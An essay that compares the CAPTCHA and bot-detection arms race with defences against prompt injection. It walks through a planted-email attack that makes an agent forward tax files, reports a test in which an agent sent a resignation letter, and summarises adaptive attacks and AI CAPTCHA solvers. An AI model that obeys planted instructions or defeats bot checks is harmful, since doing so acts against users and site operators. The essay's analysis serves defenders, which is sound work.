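# What the bot-detection arms race predicts about defending AI agents from manipulation

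## Prompt injection, bot detection and what would count as a stable outcome

Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. A third party places instructions in material the agent will read, hoping to make it act against its user's wishes. The name dates from 2022. At first most people pictured the user typing the hostile text. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider could inject instructions remotely by leaving text where the model would later retrieve it, and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

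Websites have faced a related problem for about 25 years. Bots are programs that pose as visitors to open fake accounts, try stolen passwords and copy pages in bulk, and site owners have spent those years building tests to keep them out. That contest has left a long record of prices and failures. The defence of AI agents is only a few years old, so this record may help predict where it is heading.

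### One injection, step by step

Atlas is OpenAI's browser, and its agent can click and type in the user's own sessions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sketches a hypothetical case involving tax documents. With the mechanics filled in, it goes like this:

1. The attacker sends the user an email. A passage in it tells any assistant reading the message to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.
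2. The user, who may never have opened that email, asks the agent to go through the unread mail and summarise the key points.
3. The program that runs the agent fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input, after the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model produces the next step. Normally that is a summary. If the model treats the planted passage as part of the job, it produces a command to find the tax documents and another to send them.
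5. The program carries out both commands with the user's own login, so the mail server handles an ordinary, authorised message.

None of this requires a conventional software bug. OpenAI found a working attack of the same kind in its own testing. The user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and while working on it, the agent came across a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

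### Why the model follows planted text

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) compares the model to a drive-through worker whose customer orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse to hand over the money because they know which requests a customer is entitled to make.

A language model is much less able to tell who is asking. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers label parts of the sequence, marking one stretch as the user's request and another as a tool's output, and they train the model to give the user more authority than a web page. But the labels are in the same sequence as everything else, and the model respects them only because of its training. David C (2025) concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection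 (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the style of a text can override its label inside a model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounds a piece of text, and ran them on a short conversation about gardening. Text written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct label, 83% with no label, and 85% when labelled as coming from the user. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The gardening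 result is a case study of one small open model, and the larger systems in the paper are no longer current, so the percentages will have changed. The mechanism is harder to dismiss because it follows from how developers feed text to these models.

### Bot detection, and how the roles differ

A website that wants to keep programs out can set visitors a puzzle, known as a CAPTCHA, which is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. It can also use bot scoring, which rates each visitor as human or automated from signals such as browser settings, network address and mouse movement. Attackers respond by imitating human visitors. Jarrod Overson, in *Cost vs value*, a talk from inside the bot-defence industry, describes tools that randomise the details by which a site recognises a browser and increasingly resemble real people on real devices and legitimate networks. Overson advises defenders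 to stop chasing particular scripts and addresses and to repeatedly target whatever costs the attacker most. This is a vendor's view, but it matches what economists of crime would predict.

A website tries to recognise unwanted visitors, which it can then block entirely. An agent tries to recognise unwanted instructions inside material that its user asked it to read. If the task is to handle email, the agent can't refuse to read the messages, and it can't ignore everything phrased as an instruction, since ordinary email is full of requests like "please send the form by Friday". The attacker also writes the text that the agent has to judge, whereas with a CAPTCHA the defender sets the puzzle. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the better attacks now read like plausible office correspondence, so spotting one becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often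 without the necessary context.

### The attacker's profit

Most attackers on the internet want money, and the same arithmetic constrains them whether they are sending spam, running bots or planting instructions:

**profit = N(pv − c) − F**

F is the cost of finding an attack that works, N the number of deliveries, p the chance that each delivery succeeds, v the value of a success and c the cost of a delivery. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser version, which multiplies the profit per exploit by the number of people affected and subtracts the cost of finding and building the exploit. Splitting the profit per exploit into p, v and c shows which part a given defence affects.

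Two of the terms are easy to misread. The chance p is the probability that an attack succeeds once sent, so it also depends on whether the recipient uses an agent and whether that agent has anything worth stealing. It will usually be far below the attack success rate in a laboratory test, which starts with the agent already reading the hostile text. The value v includes only the money the attacker can keep. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves depend on recruiting people to pass the money on, and that stolen bank logins reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

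Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker spends $5,000 finding an email that works on a popular agent. They send 100,000 copies at a fifth of a cent each. One in a thousand succeeds, and a success is worth $100. Each delivery then earns ten cents on average and costs 0.2 cents, so the campaign brings in $9,800 and clears $4,800 after the initial outlay. A defence can wipe out that profit through any of the five terms:

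| Term | In the example | Profit reaches zero at | A defence that moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, finding the attack | $5,000 | $9,800 | Training the model against newly found attacks |
| N, deliveries | 100,000 | about 51,000 | Blocking the campaign once someone notices it |
| p, chance of success | 0.1% | 0.052% | Filters that catch planted instructions |
| v, value of a success | $100 | $52 | Permission limits: rules outside the model on what the agent may do or send |
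| c, cost of a delivery | $0.002 | $0.05 | A charge or a computing task for each message |

Four of the five need to change by a factor of about two, but the delivery cost has to rise 25-fold because it starts so low.

The table somewhat overstates the benefit to the defender because it changes each term while assuming the attacker doesn't respond. Halving p to 0.05% makes the campaign lose $200, but if the attacker then sends 200,000 emails instead of 100,000, it makes a profit of $4,600. Sending more emails can restore the profit as long as pv is greater than c, which in this example requires more than one delivery in 50,000 to succeed. Below that point, every extra email loses money. So when deliveries are nearly free, a defence that only lowers p has to lower it a very long way unless something else caps N. Sometimes the size of an attack limits its growth. Herley notes that an attack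 reaching millions of people is hard to hide, and that its visibility attracts both defenders and rival criminals.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of automated share trading, provides less hypothetical figures. It examined false news items planted in a feed that AI trading agents read. Writing an item with a language model cost under a cent, and each additional agent reading the same feed cost the attacker nothing. The fake story led each agent to place about $16,000 of orders. Yet the paper estimates the profit from trading ahead of those orders at only around $10 per agent, and only an attacker with capital and a broker could collect it. Here c is essentially zero, and the limited protection comes from v.

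F and v can also change in the attacker's favour without anyone breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues argued that language models lower F by finding flaws in software too obscure to be worth a human's time, and raise v by searching a victim's files for what that person would pay most to protect. In 2025 they judged their own demonstration attacks still too expensive to be profitable, but noted that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

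The formula leaves out attackers who aren't after money. For a spy or a vandal, v has no market price, and a campaign that loses money may still be worth running.

### Adaptive attacks

F depends on how hard the attacker tries. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence instead of using a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. The attack success rate had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the tuned attacks raised it above 90% for most of the 12. The team allowed itself ample computing power because it wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not what breaking them would cost, so the result is strong evidence about p and weak evidence about F.

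Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets (the query budget), so a rate reported without that number is hard to interpret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays figures in which an attacker beat that model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with up to 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

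### Four ways it could end

Here, a stable equilibrium is a state in which successful attacks and defence spending stay within a narrow range for years because neither side gains much by changing its methods. Attacks can still continue. We can distinguish four outcomes, only some of which are stable equilibria.

Developers could solve injection by finding a way to separate instructions from data that holds against adaptive attackers. p would then fall to almost nothing for everyone, and people would stop thinking about injection. This would be difficult to confirm from outside. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a running log of injection research, describes a public challenge in which people sent an AI assistant 6,000 emails and none extracted its secret. That result is impressive, but zero successes in 6,000 independent tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.05%, and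 the attacker in the invented campaign above could remain viable at that rate by doubling the volume. A skilled attacker may also succeed more often than the people who enter challenges.

Attacks could persist at a steady and tolerable rate. Some would succeed every month, but companies would absorb the losses and people would keep using agents, as they keep using payment cards. OpenAI's comparison of injection with online scams, which it says are unlikely ever to be fully solved, suggests this outcome. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) also supports it. The paper asked why most internet users escape harm despite careless habits, and argued that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing a customer's dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts would yield.

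Or defenders could keep replacing defences as attackers break them. Ye and colleagues expect this for as long as models recognise known attacks without tracking where text comes from. This outcome is not stable if attackers can still profit by changing methods, with each new attack bringing a burst of profit until a new defence ends it. A chart of yearly losses might not distinguish it from a tolerable rate of loss, because the average could be flat in both cases.

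Finally, agents could lose permissions until attacks no longer matter. The model would be as easy to fool as before, but an agent that had read a stranger's email could no longer send files or spend money, so v would fall sharply. David C favours designs along these lines, in which an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This outcome could be very stable, but it would make agents less useful. Lawrence (2025) points out in *AI Injection Attacks* that an agent without access to the user's data and logins can't book a table or send a calendar reminder. Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, also describes companies racing to give agents more power for fear that a less cautious rival will win the market, which is a reason to doubt that they will accept the restriction willingly.

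Different kinds of agent may reach different stable outcomes. A coding agent can work in a sealed environment more easily than a personal assistant can.

### What past contests can and cannot teach

Older contests are useful because the attackers faced the same constraints as anyone who plants instructions for profit will face. They needed volume, a way to cash out and a method that lasted long enough to repay F. These contests have also run long enough that we can tell from prices who was winning, which we can't tell from any benchmark from the past three years.

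David C warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, breeds false confidence. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because programmers adopted a way of sending commands and user text to the database separately. Language models, according to David C, offer no equivalent way to separate the two. Memory attacks, where a program mistakes incoming data for code, exploit the same underlying confusion but have not come as close to a solution. Lawrence recounts that processors gained a feature to keep data and code apart about twenty years ago, and that the list of additional protections has kept growing ever since.

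Researchers have already drawn one wrong lesson from an earlier contest by expecting too much of automated attacks. In image recognition, automated methods that needed little computation broke nearly every defence against doctored pictures. When the field turned to language models, Nasr and colleagues write, it tried the same kind of automated search, but the resulting attacks were slow and computationally demanding, and expert humans routinely did better. Tests built on those attacks made defences look stronger than they were. The history of bot detection could lead to the opposite mistake of expecting too little from automation. Much of that contest took place while skilled human attention was scarce and expensive, and a balance that depended on that scarcity may not last once software can supply the attention for a few cents.

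## Text CAPTCHAs and the market for human solvers

Until about 2010, most CAPTCHAs were pictures of distorted text. The site drew a string of letters and digits, bent the characters, added some noise and asked visitors to type what they saw. Skilled attackers may have been scarce, but plenty of people could read the distorted text, and an industry grew up around hiring them to do it.

A text CAPTCHA is easier for a site to generate than for a program to solve. The site starts from the string, so it already has the answer, and it can produce a million more puzzles with almost no effort. A program has to work backwards from the picture, separating the characters and then identifying each one. Designers choose distortions that disrupt both steps, but they can't distort the text too much, since even fairly simple puzzles can drive customers away.

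But an attacker can pay people to read any puzzle that people can read. Solving services sell CAPTCHA answers, usually by the thousand. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) follows a single request through this market. A program called GYC Automator tries to open a Gmail account and encounters a CAPTCHA. It sends the picture to DeCaptcher, a service that charges $2 per thousand answers. DeCaptcher passes it to PixProfit, a site where workers log in to solve CAPTCHAs for $1 per thousand. A worker types the letters, the answer travels back the same way, and the program enters it and gets its account.

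### Eight services, from both sides

Motoyama and colleagues studied the market as customers and as workers. As customers, they opened accounts at eight services across the range of prices, and gathered about 7,500 puzzles from each of 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, which supplied puzzles to many other sites. Over about five months they sent every service one puzzle every five minutes, up to 28,303 requests per service. They had no answer key, so they counted the most common answer among the services as correct.

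By that measure, the services' median error rates ranged from 10% to 20%. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a hand check of about 1,000 puzzles found the answer key wrong or missing just over 8% of the time. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20. The slowest service, at 21 seconds, went out of business during the study.

In comments under a Krebs on Security article (2012), Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, later explained why sites couldn't defeat these services with a shorter time limit. Suppose ordinary visitors need 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. A 30-second limit is long enough for nearly all of them, but also for paid workers, who are at least as quick. Sending the picture from California to China and back adds only about a fifth of a second.

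The researchers also signed up as workers at PixProfit and at Kolotibablo, which supplied a large service called Antigate. They didn't want to solve puzzles for spammers, so they resubmitted each one to the same service as customers and let its other workers solve it. Over 82 days they received more than 53,000 puzzles. Microsoft's were the most common at both sites, at 26% of the puzzles from Kolotibablo and 43% of those from PixProfit.

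Kolotibablo published its top 100 earners, whose average monthly earnings were $106 in December 2009 and later fell to $47, after it cut its bonuses. To find out where workers lived, the researchers sent puzzles in 14 languages asking for the current time. Most workers copied out the instruction, but 78% of the 1,583 usable answers matched the time zone that includes China.

They also interviewed the owner of one mid-priced service, whom they call Mr. E. He said that half his revenue was profit, a tenth went on servers and bandwidth, and the rest went to workers and business partners. He had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of the traffic. The researchers couldn't check his accounts, but his claims about speed and accuracy were consistent with their own tests of his service.

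### Prices up to 2010

Job advertisements from 2007 offered workers as much as $10 per thousand puzzles. The typical offer fell to $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, when some people accepted $0.50. The work needed no training and could be done anywhere, so recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. In December 2009 one worker site announced a pay cut, saying that cheaper competitors were taking its orders.

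Retail prices in the study ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved, with $2 common. Some of the expensive services survived because the makers of spamming tools steered buyers towards them in return for a share of the revenue. This arrangement was hard to sustain, as when an independent developer wrote an add-on that let GYC Automator's users switch to DeCaptcher, which cut their costs to less than a tenth.

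Cheap labour also left pornographic sites little financial reason to use the often-repeated trick of making visitors solve CAPTCHAs before they can see the pictures. Savage pointed out that at $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs, a million visits with one CAPTCHA each are worth $1,000. The site's owner could sell the same traffic for $2,000 or more.

The market also adapted to new puzzles. On 8 December 2009 one of Microsoft's sites began using Asirra, which asks visitors to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. DeCaptcher took about five weeks to add support for it and charged $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Its workers got only 46.5% right and took a median of 39 seconds, so the new puzzle did hinder attackers, at least initially. When the researchers sent their own version of Asirra to the services without warning, workers at the $20 service solved 40% on average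 over 12 days and improved during that time. Most of the cheaper services stayed below 7%.

### Why software solvers lost

Software that reads CAPTCHAs costs almost nothing to run, which should let it undercut human solvers, but it can stop working when the puzzles change. The October 2008 version of Xrumer, a $540 tool for posting spam on web forums, could read the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. The makers of those packages then changed their puzzles, and by mid-2010 Motoyama and colleagues found only one major package that Xrumer could still beat. By then, Xrumer's developer had connected the tool to two human CAPTCHA-solving services.

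A program written specifically for reCAPTCHA was useful for a shorter time. It solved 30% of puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. News of it appeared on 15 December 2009, and by 24 January 2010 reCAPTCHA had switched to a new style of picture.

Low accuracy hurt solving programs even though they could easily retry. Many forums blocked an address after five to seven wrong answers. When the share of correct answers across a whole site suddenly fell, its operators could infer that someone was using software and change the puzzle.

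The paper gives the example of a service that pays $10,000 for a program that reads a new puzzle with 30% accuracy. The service could instead pay people $0.50 per thousand puzzles solved, so each correct answer from the program saves a twentieth of a cent. The service needs 20 million correct answers to recover the $10,000, which takes about 67 million attempts at 30% accuracy.

If a style of puzzle typically lasts 40 days once a program can read it, as with reCAPTCHA, the program would have to produce 500,000 correct answers a day to reach 20 million. That is about half of what the researchers estimated the whole industry could solve in a day. Mr. E had tried software but gave up on it as "a big waste of time" because new solvers stopped working too soon.

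Motoyama and colleagues emphasize how quickly sites could change their puzzles. The fall in wages probably mattered as much, because it raised twentyfold the number of correct answers the same $10,000 program needed to pay for itself. At the 2007 rate of $10 per thousand, that number was one million, which a busy service might have reached before the site reacted.

They also draw a more general lesson that bears directly on injection. In most security contests, including those over viruses and spam, attackers generate new instances and defenders have to recognise them. This usually favours attackers because recognition is almost always much harder than generation. CAPTCHAs reversed the roles. The site generated new puzzles, and attackers who wanted to automate had to build something that could recognise them.

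Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *How Secure is Your Website?* that software could break most text CAPTCHAs by 2014. Sites could still invent new distortions, but none that stopped programs while leaving the text readable for people. Many sites switched to image puzzles, which AI solvers could eventually solve too.

### A CAPTCHA as a charge

Attackers could buy answers for a tenth of a cent each, so a CAPTCHA couldn't keep a determined attacker out. It could still make some attacks unprofitable, because it adds the price of a solution to c, the cost of each delivery in the profit formula.

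Motoyama and colleagues illustrate this with a spammer who opens free email accounts. An earlier study of spam revenue had estimated that each message earned about $0.00001. At $1 per thousand solutions, an account costs $0.001 to open, so it has to send 100 messages to break even. If the provider closes accounts after 50 messages, a thousand accounts cost the spammer $1 and bring in $0.50. If the accounts last for 1,000 messages, they bring in $10.

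The figure of 100 is rough. The revenue estimate came from a single campaign that sent spam by a different route, and messages from established email providers are more likely to arrive, which would lower the break-even point. Buying internet addresses and other supplies would raise it. But the example shows that even a tiny charge can be useful, because it gives the provider time to catch the spammer before the account has earned back its cost.

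Savage described a CAPTCHA as a filter that raises the cost of each transaction. It removes attackers with inefficient business models and leaves a smaller group for more expensive defences, such as phone checks, to stop. A CAPTCHA also costs the site little, although it takes up legitimate visitors' time and irritates them.

A uniform charge deters the least profitable attacks first. A tenth of a cent can make it unprofitable to post links on an obscure blog, but it makes no difference to someone reselling concert tickets. Mr. E's dependence on a few very large customers is consistent with this, since presumably they had found uses that easily covered his price.

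### Has the price changed since 2010?

The best current figures are in *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), which lists seven popular services charging between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Four of the seven keep all their prices between $1 and $3. The service that charges $0.10 takes nearly two minutes to solve puzzles that the fastest competitors solve in about ten seconds, and it doesn't handle several of the newer defences.

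These prices are mostly for kinds of CAPTCHA that barely existed in 2010, including image puzzles and bot scoring. Jin and colleagues give a fairer comparison because they list text puzzles separately.

| Year | What the customer buys | Worker's pay per thousand | Price per thousand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Text | up to $10 | — | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2010 | Text | mostly $0.50–$0.75 | $1–$20, commonly $2 | Motoyama and colleagues |
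| 2012 | Text, at Antigate | $0.35–$1 | $0.70–$1 | Krebs on Security |
| 2023 | Text | $0.26 | $0.40–$1.39 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2023 | Newer puzzles and scoring | about $1 | $0.60–$3.99 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2026 | Mostly newer puzzles and scoring | — | $0.10–$5.00 | Ousat and colleagues |

Antigate, which now trades as Anti-Captcha, charged $1 for text CAPTCHAs in 2010 and $0.70 in 2023. It now charges $2 to $5 for the newer defences. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues) found services charging about $1 to $4 in 2023 and concluded that the economics had largely stayed the same since 2010.

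So the price of getting past whatever a typical site uses at the time has been fairly steady, before adjusting for inflation. Text puzzles have become cheaper to solve, but few large sites still use them. Much of that fall in price seems to have come out of workers' pay. In 2010 DeCaptcher's workers received half of what its customers paid. 2Captcha charged $1 for a thousand text puzzles in 2023 and paid its workers $0.26. An undated industry estimate in Help Net Security's *Want to get around a CAPTCHA?* puts workers' earnings at $0.18 out of $0.94.

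Sixteen years of similar prices are weak evidence of a stable equilibrium. Sites replaced text CAPTCHAs with images and then often replaced images with scoring, so defenders clearly saw something to gain from changing methods. No one can work out from the price of a solution how many attacks succeeded or how much sites spent.

### What customers use the answers for

Newer CAPTCHAs let researchers learn about the buyers of solving services. In 2010, a worker received only a picture, but now the worker's software has to load the puzzle as if from the target site, so the service has to tell it which page the customer is attacking. Nguyen and colleagues ran four automated worker accounts at two services for 92 days in 2023 and logged 425,257 requests. They altered each request so that the puzzle never loaded and they didn't help any attacker.

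They then sorted 419,648 of the requests by purpose. About 78% served spam and scams, mostly through mass account creation. Social media made up 66% of the total, and Twitter alone accounted for about 255,000 requests. Another 16% went towards unfair advantages, such as downloading pirated files in bulk, exploiting free trials and grabbing delivery shifts on Amazon Flex before other drivers could.

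Outright fraud made up only 2%, but it included some of the most lucrative uses. Bots inflated play counts on music services and tried to buy Taylor Swift tickets in Brazil the moment sales opened. Twenty-one requests came from people filing claims in class-action settlements shortly before the deadline. About another 2% were fairly harmless, mostly downloads of public records from government websites.

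The ranking could differ at other services or in another year. If a handful of customers produce most of the traffic, as they did for Mr. E, one large seller of fake Twitter accounts could be responsible for much of the social media share. The data also exclude everyone deterred by the charge, so they can't show how much abuse CAPTCHAs prevented. Still, opening accounts in bulk was a major use in both 2010 and 2023, which suggests that the charge never rose high enough to make it unprofitable.

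### The expectation for injection

In prompt injection, the attacker writes the text and the defender has to handle it, as is usual in security. The defender therefore can't respond to a failure by issuing a new puzzle, as a CAPTCHA designer can.

The text CAPTCHA therefore suggests that defences that rely on recognising injected instructions will keep failing against rewritten attacks, and that rewriting an attack will usually take less work than updating the defence. A filter that held up against adaptive attacks for a year or two without constant retraining would be good evidence against this. Such a filter could exist, since CAPTCHA designers, who generated the distorted text, eventually lost to software that could read nearly anything a person could.

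## Image CAPTCHAs and AI solvers

Once software could read nearly any distorted text, many websites moved to picture puzzles. In a typical one, the visitor sees a grid of photographs and selects every square that contains a bus. In others, the visitor slides a jigsaw piece into its gap or rotates a picture of an animal until it is upright.

In 2010, software solvers rarely paid for themselves because sites kept changing their puzzles. Machine vision has removed that obstacle for most picture puzzles, but human workers are often still cheaper. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *COGNITION* that commercial solving services have begun to combine human workers with software.

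### What a puzzle costs the visitor

A site could stop today's solvers with a sufficiently difficult puzzle, but its customers would have to solve it too. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, timed 1,400 people as they solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then common on popular websites. They compared the results with the best published figures for software:

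| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Google image grids | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha image puzzles | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | — | 5.3 | 96% |

The human accuracy figure for text CAPTCHAs understates how well people read them, because it measures how often people's answers matched one another, including capitalization. The software figures come from separate papers with their own test conditions. Even so, people had no clear advantage over software on any of these puzzles.

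On hCaptcha's difficult setting, people's accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, and their average solving time rose from about 19 seconds to 32. Solving times also rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants quit before the end. Those who encountered the CAPTCHAs while filling in sign-up forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had agreed just to solve CAPTCHAs, and nearly half of the quitters in the sign-up group left before solving one. A real site should lose fewer people because it usually asks for one CAPTCHA, not ten. But the participants were paid to continue, so ordinary visitors may be more willing to quit.

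### From single-purpose programs to general models

*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reviews earlier solvers. An attack from 2016 solved 71% of Google's image challenges. By 2020 another attack had reached 83%, taking about 20 seconds per challenge, and in 2024 a program trained on 14,000 images passed every session in testing. But these programs recognised only the objects in their training data. The 2024 program skipped any puzzle about boats, taxis, tractors or stairs, so Google could have hindered it by asking about boats more often.

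General models that accept both pictures and text don't have this limitation. Wang and colleagues tested seven of them, all from 2025, on 378 puzzles of 18 types. They sent each model the picture and the instruction, without any software designed for particular puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 61% on the first try. For 11 of the 18 types, the models' average success rate was above 40%. An attacker who succeeds 40% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting through within three tries.

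Attackers care most about the cost per solved puzzle, which is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs two cents and works one time in ten, each solved puzzle costs 20 cents on average. With GPT-5, the easier types of puzzle cost less than 10 cents per solved puzzle, while six hard types cost 10 to 100 times more.

Other teams have written software that guides a general model through the puzzle. Salman and Bicakci report that one such system, Halligan, which uses OpenAI's older GPT-4o, solved 61% of puzzles from 26 families and cost $2.40 per hundred solutions. They report that another, Oedipus, which breaks a puzzle into smaller steps, cost $3 to $13 per hundred solutions and took more than 100 seconds per puzzle.

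This changes the 2010 calculation, in which a service first had to recover what it had spent on a program. For someone who rents a general model, F, the initial cost in the profit formula, is close to zero, so a site can no longer make an investment worthless by changing its puzzles.

### A simulated year of monthly changes

Salman and Bicakci also studied a solver that learns from every puzzle it encounters. It pairs a small, fast image recogniser with a slower general model, which takes over when the recogniser's confidence is low. The general model's answers then become training examples for the recogniser.

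After training on ten photographs of taxis, about as many as two puzzles supply, the recogniser identified 96% of taxis in new photographs. It identified only 48% of boats, which vary much more in appearance and had only six training photographs. Training it to recognise taxis or tractors from five photographs also reduced its accuracy on the objects it could already recognise by about seven percentage points.

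On Google's public demonstration page, the full system passed all 100 sessions and solved 88% of 206 puzzles on the first attempt. It took a median of 17 seconds per puzzle, about as long as a person takes. A site with something to protect, such as a ticket seller, might be stricter than a demonstration page.

The researchers then simulated a site that defended against the recogniser by slightly altering the pixels in its photographs to mislead it. The first set of changes cut the recogniser's accuracy from 83% to zero. The general model, which the changes didn't target, fell only from 79% to 75%, so it could still label the altered photographs. Retraining the recogniser on about 1,800 of them, roughly 200 puzzles' worth, raised its accuracy to 57%, and retraining on about 10,800 raised it to 65%.

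The simulated year repeated this contest every month:

1. The site trains its own copy of the recogniser, starting from the same published model and data.
2. It works out new pixel changes that fool the copy and applies them to its puzzles.
3. The solver encounters the altered photographs, and its accuracy falls.
4. The general model labels those photographs, and the recogniser retrains on them.

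Over the 12 rounds, the recogniser's accuracy averaged 58% when each new set of changes arrived and 62% after retraining. When it could pass uncertain photographs to the general model, its average accuracy before retraining rose to 70%.

The site did much better when it could copy the solver exactly. In one version, the solver trained on perfect labels and the site reproduced every detail of that training. The solver's accuracy at the start of each round then averaged 28%. When the general model supplied the labels instead, it mislabelled about 30% of the altered photographs. These errors made the real solver different enough from the site's copy that many of the site's changes no longer worked on it. Error-prone labels therefore protected the solver at least as well as perfect ones.

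The simulation somewhat favors the solver, since the site never targets the general model or switches to a different kind of puzzle. Even after retraining, the solver's accuracy on altered photographs remained about 20 points below the original 83%. These figures are per photograph, and a solver that gets 62% of photographs right could fail many grids of nine, though the simulation didn't measure how many. The simulation is good evidence that a site can't rely on small alterations to an existing puzzle, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of puzzle.

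### Dollars per thousand

Salman and Bicakci ran their solver on their own hardware and don't report a cost. The median session lasted 35 seconds, so if a suitable graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and handles one session at a time, a thousand sessions would cost about $20. Judging by the component timings, recognition takes only a few seconds of each session, so sharing the processor among several sessions could reduce the cost to a few dollars per thousand.

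| Solver | Puzzles | Success | Dollars per thousand solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, through a service | Newer puzzles | 80–90% | commonly 1–3 |
| Salman and Bicakci's solver | Google image grids | 88% at first attempt | perhaps 2–20 |
| Halligan | 26 families | 61% | 24 |
| Oedipus | Reasoning puzzles | 64% | 30–130 |
| GPT-5 alone | Easier types | mostly above 40% at first attempt | under 100 |
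| GPT-5 alone | Six hard types | 0–30% at first attempt | up to 10,000 |

Wang and colleagues say that solving the easier types costs about as much as using human solvers. But they assume that people charge $5 to $20 per thousand puzzles, which is several times what most services charge now. At current prices, Halligan costs about ten times as much as a human worker, and solving the hard types with GPT-5 costs hundreds or thousands of times as much. Only the specialised solver comes close to human prices, and only on the puzzles it specialises in.

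This gap probably won't last. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of model performance fell at least ninefold in three years. At that rate, Halligan's $24 would fall to about $2.70 within three years.

### Puzzles that agents still fail

The six hard types in *COGNITION* require counting, matching a rotation, picking out small patches, or clicking exact points. GPT-5 often identified the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. When asked to add up the dice in a picture, it explained the rules correctly but answered 92 instead of 69. In another puzzle, it described how to trace a car's route but clicked more than 700 pixels from its end.

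Extra help made little difference. Showing GPT-5 two solved examples first raised its score on rotation puzzles from 0% to 50%, but on another type it repeatedly described the example picture as if it were the puzzle. Giving it a memory of its failed attempts raised its success rate within three tries from 21% to 24% across nine difficult types.

Wang and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign an easy puzzle. The solver had to click within 15 pixels of each of an animal's visible eyes, instead of selecting the squares that contain the animal. GPT-5's success rate fell from above 95% to zero, and the best model tested reached 23%. The researchers argue that people would find the new task natural, but they tested it only on models.

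Newer models have already closed part of the gap. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *HLL* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles from ten families. It clicked objects in a photograph in the right order 97% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the objects were icons. GPT-5 had scored 10% on *COGNITION*'s ordered-click puzzles. The difference is large, but it doesn't give a precise rate of progress because the two tests use different puzzles.

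Opus 4.6's score fell to 62% on harder versions of five CAPTCHA families, and to 24% when the test also checked whether the recorded clicks and drags were a valid way to reach the answer. The best model on that test scored 45%. Such checks are more like bot scoring than like puzzles.

Better software and training can also help weaker models. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had older models map the objects in a picture in writing before acting, then check the planned action. This raised one model's score from 25% to 47% across 20 puzzle families, though counting and exact placement remained difficult. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained a freely downloadable model on computer-generated puzzles. Its success on new puzzles of the same kinds rose from about 30% to over 80%, with mixed results on real CAPTCHAs. An attacker who imitates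 a site's puzzle generator can therefore produce as much training data as they need.

### The Anthropic transcript

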